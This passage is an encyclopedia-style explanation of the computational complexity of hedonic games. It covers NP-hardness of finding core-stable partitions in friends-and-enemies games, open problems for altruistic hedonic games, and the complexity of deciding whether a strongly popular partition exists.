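Peters points out that SAT solvers can often handle NP-complete problems in practice, so deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists may be feasible for many real games. Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists will probably take exponentially many calls to a solver.

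Finding a core-stable partition can be NP-hard even when one is guaranteed to exist. Woeginger's survey describes games in which each player values a friend at 1 and an enemy at −n. Every group in a core-stable partition must then consist of mutual friends. One group must also be a largest set of mutual friends in the game, because otherwise the members of such a set would leave to form their own group. Finding such a set is NP-hard. If a friend is instead worth n and an enemy −1, a core-stable partition still always exists, but a standard graph algorithm finds one quickly.

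The classification is incomplete for some newer models, such as altruistic hedonic games, in which players also take their friends' satisfaction into account. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completes the proof that checking whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete in every variant, but leaves open the complexity of deciding whether such a partition exists.

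The complexity of other stability concepts falls between levels of the polynomial hierarchy. A partition is strongly popular if it beats every other partition in a majority vote of the players. A game has at most one such partition, since two would each have to beat the other. A reduction that turned each solution of a quantified formula into a stable partition would usually produce several, so it could not work here. In *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, Gilboa (2026) proves that deciding whether an additively separable game has a strongly popular partition is complete for PCW, a recently defined class that contains Δ₂ᴾ and lies within Σ₂ᴾ. If no value is negative, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the only candidate is the partition that puts all players in one group, and it is strongly popular exactly when the positive values connect everyone.
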